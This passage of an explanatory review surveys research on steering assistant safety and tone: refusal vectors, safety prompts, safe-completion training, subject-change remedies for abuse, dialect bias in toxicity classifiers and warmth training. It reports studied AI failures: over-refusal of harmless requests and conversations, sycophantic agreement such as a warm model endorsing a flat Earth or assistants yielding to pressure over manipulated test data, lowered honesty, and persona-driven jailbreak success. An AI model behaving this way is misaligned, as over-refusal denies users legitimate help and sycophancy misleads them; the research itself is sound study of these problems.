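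The researchers wrote requests in five categories: addiction, alcohol, betting, horror and sex. Existing assistants answered all of these requests by default, so any refusal in the test had to come from the added rule. For requests that broke an active rule, the vectors learned to produce a refusal. For other requests, the researchers added a penalty whenever the vectors changed the model's behaviour:

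penalty = KL(p(next token | request) ‖ p(next token | vectors, request))

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero when the model assigns the same probabilities with the vectors as without them.

Separately trained vectors interfered with each other. When Peng and colleagues combined the vectors for two categories, the model refused only around 50% of the requests it should have refused, and with three categories only around 33%. One would expect these rates if only one category's vectors had any effect. The researchers remedied this by training the vectors in combination. Because five categories have 31 possible combinations, and each new category roughly doubles that number, they fixed the amount of training data for each size of combination and divided it among the combinations of that size.

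The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B with one and four active categories. Wrong refusals are refusals of requests that broke no active rule.

| Method | Correct refusals, one category | Wrong refusals, one category | Correct refusals, four categories | Wrong refusals, four categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules written in the system prompt | 76.7% | 10.2% | 44.5% | 13.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 99.4% | 7.3% | 98.9% | 6.1% |
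| Five learned vectors per category | 99.8% | 4.3% | 100.0% | 1.8% |

Written rules became much less effective as their number grew, but the jointly trained vectors did not. The vectors also needed about 20,000 trained parameters per category, compared with 33.6 million for fine-tuning. The researchers could add a category later without retraining the old vectors. Wrong refusals were more common on a smaller model with three billion parameters, at 8.4% with one category.

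The test conditions were easy for the vectors, because the test requests came from the same process as the training requests and included no jailbreaks or attempts to disguise a question about betting as something else. The written rules were used without any training, and newer or larger models might follow them better.

### Several attributes at once

An assistant's tags can control traits other than refusal. SteerLM, which Dong and colleagues introduced in 2023, tags each answer with scores for traits such as helpfulness, humour and toxicity. *HelpSteer* (2023) applied this method to Llama 2. A 13-billion-parameter model learned from human ratings to predict nine attributes and then scored the training answers. A 70-billion-parameter model learned to write answers that match given scores. At generation time, the researchers set toxicity, humour and creativity to 0.

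This is conditional training with numbers instead of words, and it has the same weakness as earlier tags. *HelpSteer2* (2024) points out that the original method doesn't explicitly make the answers match the requested scores. The paper's revised version, SteerLM 2.0, uses Bayes' rule to work out how probable each answer should be given the scores. It then samples several answers to a request and trains the model towards those probabilities.

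SteerLM would work well for comparing style and safety directly. An operator could request low toxicity alone, then a pleasant trait alone, and count the unsafe answers under each setting. The settings in *HelpSteer* fix several attributes at once, so they can't show which attribute makes an answer safe.

### Telling an assistant to be calm or to be safe

In the 2020 chatbot experiments, the "calm" tag had a lower flag rate than the "safe" tag by one automatic measure. With a modern assistant, an operator can write "be calm" or "be safe" in the system prompt. An instruction like "be safe" is called a safety preprompt. Developers can also fine-tune the model on the answers it gives under such an instruction, so that it behaves the same way without the instruction.

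No published test seems to compare how often a model gives unsafe answers when told to use a pleasant tone and when told plainly to be safe. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) includes safety instructions and personas, such as a kindergarten teacher who explains everything simply, among its 20 system prompts, but it studies how prompts change a model's computation. The other available studies each cover part of the question.

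In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) compared the label "You are a safety monitor" with a description of about 150 tokens that told the model to consider the intent behind a request, explain its concerns and suggest safer alternatives. Of 79 jailbreak prompts, the model refused 42 (53.2%) without a persona, 49 (62.0%) with the label and 56 (70.9%) with the description. The model refused seven more prompts with the description than with the label, but that difference is about 1.2 standard errors and could easily be chance.

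Personas in general didn't help. Averaged over 12 personas, including a writer, a mathematician and a critic, refusal rates on three instruction-tuned models stayed within one percentage point of the original. None of the 12 was defined mainly by a pleasant tone. The description of the safety monitor also differs from "calm", a trait unrelated to safety, because it describes safe behaviour in more detail.

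Some personas make an assistant less safe. In *Persona Non Grata* (2026), the attack success rate for Llama-3.1-8B was 3.3% with no persona and 17.3% with personality descriptions in the system prompt. The most dangerous persona was low in conscientiousness. This fits the 2020 results, in which flag rates varied widely by style, but it does not support the idea that adding a personality makes a model safer.

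### More caution or better judgement

Counting refusals of harmful requests can't show whether an instruction improves a model's judgement, since refusing everything would also raise the count. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separated the two with a measure from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(share of unsafe requests refused) − z(share of safe requests refused)

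Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. If a model refuses safe and unsafe requests equally often, d′ is 0. If a model becomes more cautious but no better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones, it refuses more of both, and d′ stays the same.

The researchers tested 13 models with 72 system prompts. Some prompts only named a priority, such as "Be safety-first when responding." Others stated when to refuse or answer, and the most detailed also told the model what to do in doubtful cases. More detail made the models more willing to refuse but barely improved how well they distinguished unsafe requests from safe ones, as measured by d′. Average d′ was 2.36 for the vague prompts and 2.41 for the most detailed. With the most detailed prompts, a model with average scores would refuse about 80% of unsafe requests instead of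 75%, and about 6% of safe ones instead of 5%. d′ varied far more between models, from 0.98 to 3.02 among the ten that received the full set of requests.

The labels in this study were noisy. A small language model classified the answers, and a human rater who checked 105 of them agreed with 69% of the final labels. Each of the three newest commercial models answered only about 30 requests per prompt. Even so, the effect on willingness to refuse appeared in nearly every model.

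The same calculation applies to the XSTest results for refusal tokens and the safety bit. The two methods use different base models, so each row can be compared only with the other row in its pair.

| Setting | Safe requests refused | Unsafe requests refused | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal marker switched off | 5.6% | 63.5% | 1.9 |
| Refusal marker in normal use | 16.4% | 90.5% | 2.3 |
| Safety bit set to 1 | 4.8% | 39.0% | 1.4 |
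| Safety bit chosen by the module | 67.2% | 99.5% | 2.1 |

In both pairs, the tag greatly changed how often the model refused. The values of d′ also rose, but by less than two standard errors in each pair. A tag that only changes willingness to refuse is still useful, because operators differ in which mistake they would rather avoid. But it can't replace a model that recognises harmful requests more accurately.

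Personas may even make models worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) found that at the start of a conversation, models with an assigned persona were more likely than models without one to follow harmful requests and also more likely to refuse harmless ones. Both differences lower d′. As the conversations went on, the models with personas refused more of the unsafe requests and became more like the models without them.

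There is little evidence that a pleasant style makes modern assistants safer than a plain safety instruction does. The 2020 result concerned offensive replies, which depend heavily on tone, but a polite assistant can still give dangerous instructions. A detailed description of safe behaviour may work better than a bare label, though the clearest effect of adding detail so far is that assistants refuse more often.

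### Judging the answer instead of the request

Refusal markers and safety bits both commit the model to answering or refusing before it has written anything, but the request sometimes doesn't contain enough information to make that choice. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, give the example of a technical question about igniting fireworks from a distance. OpenAI's o3 model answered it in full when the wording was neutral and refused when the wording sounded more suspicious, although both versions asked for the same information.

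OpenAI's alternative, safe-completion training, uses no tags. The model learns to choose between a direct answer, a limited answer that leaves out dangerous detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. It then practises with a reward based on the finished answer:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. Suppose a full answer to the fireworks question scores 1.0 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, a bare refusal scores 0.1 and 1.0, and general advice on standards and licensed suppliers scores 0.6 and 1.0. The rewards are then 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so the model learns to give the general advice. These invented scores show why a bare refusal is no longer the best response to a doubtful request.

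The researchers trained two otherwise similar models, one to refuse and one to give safe completions, and tested them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion model gave safer answers to requests that could serve good or bad purposes, and about equally safe answers to the rest. On malicious requests, its safe answers were also more helpful than the refusal-trained model's, by over one point on a scale from 1 to 4, mainly because they offered warnings and alternatives. Human reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%.

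The safe-completion model's unsafe answers tended to be less harmful. OpenAI also used the method in GPT-5. On prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. Those two models differ in many other ways, so the matched pair is better evidence about the training method.

Even the matched pair doesn't isolate the value of judging answers, because the new method also rewarded helpful alternatives. A refusal-trained model rewarded for suggesting them might have closed some of the gap in helpfulness. Still, the results show that limiting a model to helping or refusing leaves out useful responses. Si and colleagues' constructive mode offers a similar alternative to refusal through a tag, but nobody seems to have compared the two methods on the same model.

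## Hostile users, biased labels and the cost of a warm tone

### Polite agreement

A polite reply can still be offensive if it agrees with an offensive remark. In one of Xu and colleagues' adversarial conversations, a person calls old people gross. The chatbot without safety training replies, "Old people are gross, I agree," and adds that it likes to play with its dogs. A calm tag would do little to discourage this reply, because its tone is already calm.

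*Just Say No* (Baheti, Sap and colleagues, 2021) measured how often people and chatbots agree with offensive comments. The researchers collected 2,000 Reddit conversations and had DialoGPT and GPT-3 add replies. Five crowdworkers then marked which messages in each conversation were offensive and whether each message agreed with the earlier ones. Human replies agreed with offensive comments 42% of the time, compared with 13% for safe comments. The researchers suggest this is because people who dislike an offensive comment often don't answer it. The chatbots had learned the same tendency, and both were almost twice as likely to agree with an offensive comment as with a safe one.

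A blocklist would miss nearly all of DialoGPT's offensive replies. Only 3.35% of them contained a word from a list of 378 offensive terms, compared with 66.47% of Reddit users' offensive replies.

Baheti and colleagues then tried using tags to reduce agreement. They trained classifiers on the crowdworkers' labels, ran them on 5 million Reddit conversations, and kept about 250,000 confidently labelled replies for each experiment. One tag recorded whether a reply was safe or offensive, and another whether it agreed with the previous comment or was neutral. They had no tag for disagreement because they found only about 10,000 confident examples. For comparison, they also fine-tuned DialoGPT on only the safe, neutral replies, without tags. Two annotators judged each chatbot's answers to 250 offensive conversations, and a third settled their disagreements.

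| Chatbot | Agrees | Disagrees | Offensive | Makes sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT, unaltered | 21.2% | 7.2% | 26.0% | 65.2% |
| DialoGPT with "safe" and "neutral" tags | 21.6% | 9.2% | 22.8% | 84.0% |
| DialoGPT trained further on safe, neutral replies | 17.2% | 8.4% | 18.4% | 77.2% |
| Blender | 26.0% | 14.4% | 13.6% | 91.2% |

The tags did not change agreement. Further training lowered it by four percentage points, but that is only 1.1 standard errors. The evidence that further training had an effect on offensive replies is somewhat stronger, at 2.1 standard errors.

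The raw figures may slightly understate the tags' effect, because a third of the unaltered model's replies made no sense. If the annotators rarely counted those replies as agreement, the share of sensible replies that agreed fell from about 33% to 26% with the tags and 22% with further training.

Blender, the 2.7-billion-parameter chatbot that Xu and colleagues started from, was the least offensive of the four. It agreed the most, often opening with "I know right?", but it also disagreed the most, so it may just take a position more often than DialoGPT, a much smaller model.

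Baheti and colleagues used only their classifiers to evaluate the safe tag on its own. On 500 offensive conversations, the share of offensive replies was 29.6% both with and without the tag, but the share of replies agreeing with the previous comment rose from 13.8% to 22.4%, a rise of 3.6 standard errors. One possible reason is that most safe replies in the training data answered harmless remarks, where agreeing does no damage. But the stance classifier was poor, with an F1 score of 41 for detecting agreement. For the version with both tags, it classified 11.4% of replies as agreeing, while human annotators found 21.6%.

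### Rewriting replies as changes of subject

After a hostile remark, most of the replies a tag can favour may be bad. Xu and colleagues tried two remedies that respond to the remark itself and supply a better reply.

The researchers call one method "baking in" the safety layer. A classifier checks each training example, and if it flags either the last remark or the reply, a script replaces the reply with a change of subject, picked from 1,087 topics the researchers considered safe. In one example, the remark is "I hate everyone. Acceptable?" and the original reply was hateful too, so the new reply proposes talking about Party City, a chain of shops. Training on these examples gives the chatbot practice in responding to abuse, which it would lose if they were filtered out.

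The other remedy leaves the chatbot unchanged and adds an external classifier that checks the user's message and the chatbot's planned reply. If the classifier flags either one, the program changes the subject. The table compares the two remedies on the adversarial test and shows how often each version changed the subject in friendly conversations.

| Version of the 2.7-billion-parameter chatbot | Acceptable replies, adversarial test | Changes of subject, friendly chats |
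|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 55.0% | – |
| Rewritten replies from pretraining onwards | 68.3% | 0.0% |
| Rewritten replies in fine-tuning only | 75.6% | 0.0% |
| External classifier for sensitive topics | 73.3% | 8.0% |
| External safety classifier | 87.2% | 2.6% |
| External safety classifier trained on adversarial dialogues | 94.4% | 0.3% |
| The same, with the topic classifier | 96.6% | 4.8% |

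Both remedies did far better than the gendered-word tag, which scored 55.6% on the same chatbot. The second column is needed because a chatbot that always changed the subject would score very well in the first.

The version fine-tuned on rewritten replies changed the subject on 66.1% of ordinary Reddit openings, a problem that barely showed in the friendly chats. A similar rule had removed only about 30% of the Reddit training data, so the chatbot was avoiding many harmless conversations. The version trained on rewritten replies from pretraining onwards changed the subject on 97.2% of Reddit openings. Its rewritten examples came mostly from Reddit, so it had probably learned to change the subject whenever text looked like Reddit.

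Developers can adjust this by changing how often the chatbot sees rewritten examples in fine-tuning. At a lower setting, the chatbot changed the subject for 12.6% of the Reddit openings, and the toxicity classifier flagged 5.6% of its replies. At the setting used in the adversarial test, the classifier flagged 0.9%. With the safe tag instead, it flagged 8.0%, and the chatbot never changed the subject.

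The wording matters too. Xu and colleagues tried a fixed reply in which the chatbot apologised for not knowing what to say, and 60% of crowdworkers said they would rather talk at length to the original chatbot than to this version. When the chatbot changed the subject instead, the split was 54% to 46%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

### Learning from hostile conversations

Training on adversarial dialogues raised the external classifier's F1 score from about 61 to 80.8 on messages from such dialogues. A version given only single messages, without the earlier conversation, reached 78.3, so most of the gain came from the hostile examples and only a little from the conversational context.

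The classifier would probably do worse on a new kind of attack than its 94.4% result suggests, because Xu and colleagues collected its training and test conversations in the same way, from crowdworkers with the same instructions. The classifier also missed some plain provocations. In one, a person asked the chatbot whether it would kill someone if nobody could see, and the chatbot called this "a tough question" and said it didn't know if it could.

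An external classifier also requires the operator to run a second model, and anyone who downloads an open chatbot can remove the classifier. A chatbot trained on rewritten replies needs a classifier only during training, and the behaviour stays in its weights. That is a reason to keep working on rewritten replies despite their lower score.

A chatbot that changes the subject after an offensive remark avoids endorsing the remark but doesn't object to it. Xu and colleagues describe earlier studies that disagree about the best response to abuse. In one, people preferred a chatbot that apologised and acknowledged feelings over one that avoided the subject. In another, changing the subject and using the person's name worked best to stop further abuse. The studies implemented these strategies differently, so their results are hard to compare.

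### Labels that penalise a dialect

Safe tags, rewritten replies and external classifiers all rely on a classifier to identify unsafe text. Xu and colleagues cite a 2019 finding by Maarten Sap and others that common hate-speech datasets link features of African American English with toxicity. A classifier trained on such data can treat the dialect itself as a sign of abuse. Hartmann and colleagues found that names of groups cause a similar error in commercial moderation services.

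An invented example shows how these errors can affect a tagged model. Suppose that 10% of a set of harmless replies are in African American English and the rest are in standard English. A lenient classifier labels 98% of the standard English replies as safe, but only 90% of the African American English ones. A strict classifier labels 50% of the standard English replies as safe and 20% of the African American English ones.

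| Classifier | Dialect's share of text tagged safe | Dialect's share of text tagged unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 9.3% | 35.7% |
| Strict | 4.3% | 15.1% |

The safe tag hardly changes how often the model writes in the dialect when the classifier is lenient, but cuts the dialect's share by more than half when the classifier is strict. Korbak and colleagues' tag worked well partly because they set a very strict threshold, so an operator who does the same should check how it affects dialects.

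Even in the lenient case, an external classifier would wrongly flag 10% of harmless messages in African American English and 2% of those in standard English, so the chatbot would change the subject five times as often when people write harmless messages in the dialect. Even when the chatbot doesn't change the subject, these people may get worse replies. Xu and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which chatbots answered more offensively when the researchers switched a message to the dialect.

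Two papers from 2021 tested how detoxification affects language models. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Albert Xu, Eshaan Pathak and colleagues gave detoxified models prompts in African American English and prompts that mentioned minority identities. The models' text got worse, especially on these prompts, and the paper attributes this to misleading correlations in toxicity datasets. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues also found that detoxified models became worse at predicting text about marginalised groups or in their dialects. Human raters often disagreed with the high toxicity scores that remained after strong detoxification.

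A style tag could have the same fault. If a style classifier seldom labels text in a dialect as "calm", the calm tag will suppress that dialect, although nobody intended it to. Xu and colleagues didn't report results by dialect for any of their tags.

Better labels would help. Sap and his co-authors proposed telling annotators a writer's likely dialect or race before they judge a message. But labels can also miss offensive remarks. Xu and colleagues relied on agreement among several annotators in the United States, and they warn that this can overlook remarks that offend only a minority.

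### Warm models make more mistakes

A friendly style may also make a model less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) fine-tuned five language models to sound warmer. The models ranged from an eight-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o. For the training data, they took 1,617 conversations between people and ChatGPT and asked GPT-4o to rewrite the 3,667 replies in the voice of a close, supportive friend, without changing the facts.

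The original and warm models then answered open-ended questions on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The researchers added personal remarks to some questions, such as an expression of sadness or a wrong belief ("I think the answer is London" after a question about the capital of France). The figures below come from the later version in *Nature*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*.

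| Question | Extra errors by the warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Plain | 7.4 |
| With admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| With sadness | 11.9 |
| With a wrong belief | 11 |
| With a wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

These estimates come from several regressions, so small differences between rows mean little. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, well above the 7.4-point average for plain questions. That average is still a large increase, given that the original error rates ran from 4% to 35%.

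In the paper's main example, a user feels down and believes that the Earth is flat. The original model says that it is a sphere. The warm model sympathises and then agrees that the Earth is flat. This is an example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

Bayes' rule suggests why a warm tag could have this effect. Suppose a model corrects the user 95% of the time and agrees 5%. If a classifier would label 10% of corrections and 50% of agreements as warm, asking for warmth raises agreement from 5% to 21%. These numbers are invented, but Ibrahim and colleagues started from a similar hypothesis, that warm language and avoiding contradiction occur together in human writing. Their training should have been less prone to this problem than a tag, because GPT-4o rewrote every reply instead of selecting those that were already warm.

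### Is warmth to blame?

Fine-tuning can damage a model whatever the tone of the training text, so Ibrahim and colleagues ran several checks. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals and did about as well on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest Llama lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The warm models' answers were shorter, at 734 characters against 877, but adjusting for length reduced the gap on plain questions only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

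The most informative check used the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold style. The 2025 version tested this on two models and the 2026 version on three. Depending on the model and the type of question, the cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than the originals'. The cold models made fewer errors than the warm models in 79% of the comparisons, by a statistically significant margin. Telling three of the original models to be warm in a system prompt also raised errors, but less consistently.

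However, the cold style is also more direct and concise than the warm one, which might help a model get to the right answer. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) therefore used a different control in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They assembled 15,870 conversations from the same source and trained some models on the original replies and others on warm rewrites. The table averages accuracy over TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA, three of the tests that Ibrahim and colleagues also used.

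| Model | Before fine-tuning | Trained on original replies | Trained on warm rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66% | 62% | 60% |
| Qwen3-8B | 67% | 62% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 8B | 63% | 54% | 58% |

Accuracy fell by about six points on average with either kind of reply. Shi and colleagues conclude that the main cause is the mismatch between casual conversations and factual tests, not warmth.

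Their result shows that fine-tuning alone can do this much damage to small models. It is weaker evidence about the larger models, and the questions also differed. Two of the three tests in the table were multiple choice, which gives a warm model little room to soften or distort an answer. Their sycophancy test was also a forced choice. Before any fine-tuning, the models resisted the user's view only 4% to 6% of the time, so they could hardly get worse.

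A second experiment by Shi and colleagues again suggests that warmth itself can cause problems. They wrote 4,803 training examples that matched the tests. They trained one set of models on warm answers throughout and another on answers whose tone suited each task, such as firm answers to users who were wrong and warm ones to users in distress. This time, accuracy on the factual tests barely fell for either set. But the warm models were less honest on MASK, which checks whether a model under pressure contradicts its own stated beliefs.

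| Model | Honest answers before fine-tuning | Always warm | Tone suited to the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50% | 27% | 42% |
| Qwen3-8B | 31% | 22% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 8B | 68% | 55% | 62% |

With only 125 questions, the smaller gaps could be due to chance, and the firm examples probably improved the results in the last column. In the larger experiment, the warm versions were somewhat more honest than those trained on the original replies. Most plausibly, poorly matched training data can cause a general loss of accuracy, while constant warmth adds a narrower risk when a user pushes for a particular answer. Training the larger models on the original replies and asking them the same open-ended questions would show how much each factor contributes.

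Shi and colleagues' prompt tests also suggest that the effect depends on the model. GPT-4o-mini's score on TriviaQA fell from 73% to 62% when the model was told to be warm at all times. Telling it to be warm only when the user was emotional avoided this loss. For Llama-3.1-8B, the prompt for constant warmth halved the score on medical reasoning but raised the score on school mathematics from 39% to 65%, perhaps because its detailed instructions led to more careful reasoning.

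### Warm but firm

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training models on examples of warm disagreement, such as replies by skilled therapists. The training text for a style tag could likewise include friendly replies that correct people.

*Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that ordinary warmth training made its models less safe. Training them with a persona low in agreeableness, the tendency to go along with others, made them safer, and their text was still warmer than the original models'. The paper suggests that warmth and compliance may have similar directions in a model's activations, so that pushing a model towards one also pushes it towards the other. Its measurements fit this explanation only loosely, because ordinary warmth training also reduced the overlap between the two directions but still made the models less safe.

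Current models show the same tension when operators control them with prompts. In *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026), a simulated user pressured eight models, including GPT-6-Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, over five messages. In one conversation, a user anxious about a performance review wants help justifying the manipulation of test data. A language model judged whether the assistant gave in and whether it acknowledged the user's feelings. Its scores agreed with human labels about as well as human labels agreed with each other.

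With an ordinary prompt, the assistants gave in or flattered the user in 26% to 64% of the conversations designed to test this. A prompt that put accuracy first reduced these failures for every model but also made the replies colder. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, sycophantic failures fell from 64.4% to 7.4%, while failures to respond properly to the user's feelings rose from 5.5% to 41.8%.

Pulipaka and colleagues then wrote a prompt that asked for firmness and proportionate warmth, and tried it on four of the models. It cut Gemini's sycophantic failures to 24.9%, and GPT-6-Astra's from 27.4% to 8.2%. All four models acknowledged feelings at least as often as they had with the ordinary prompt. The researchers tuned this prompt against their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere.
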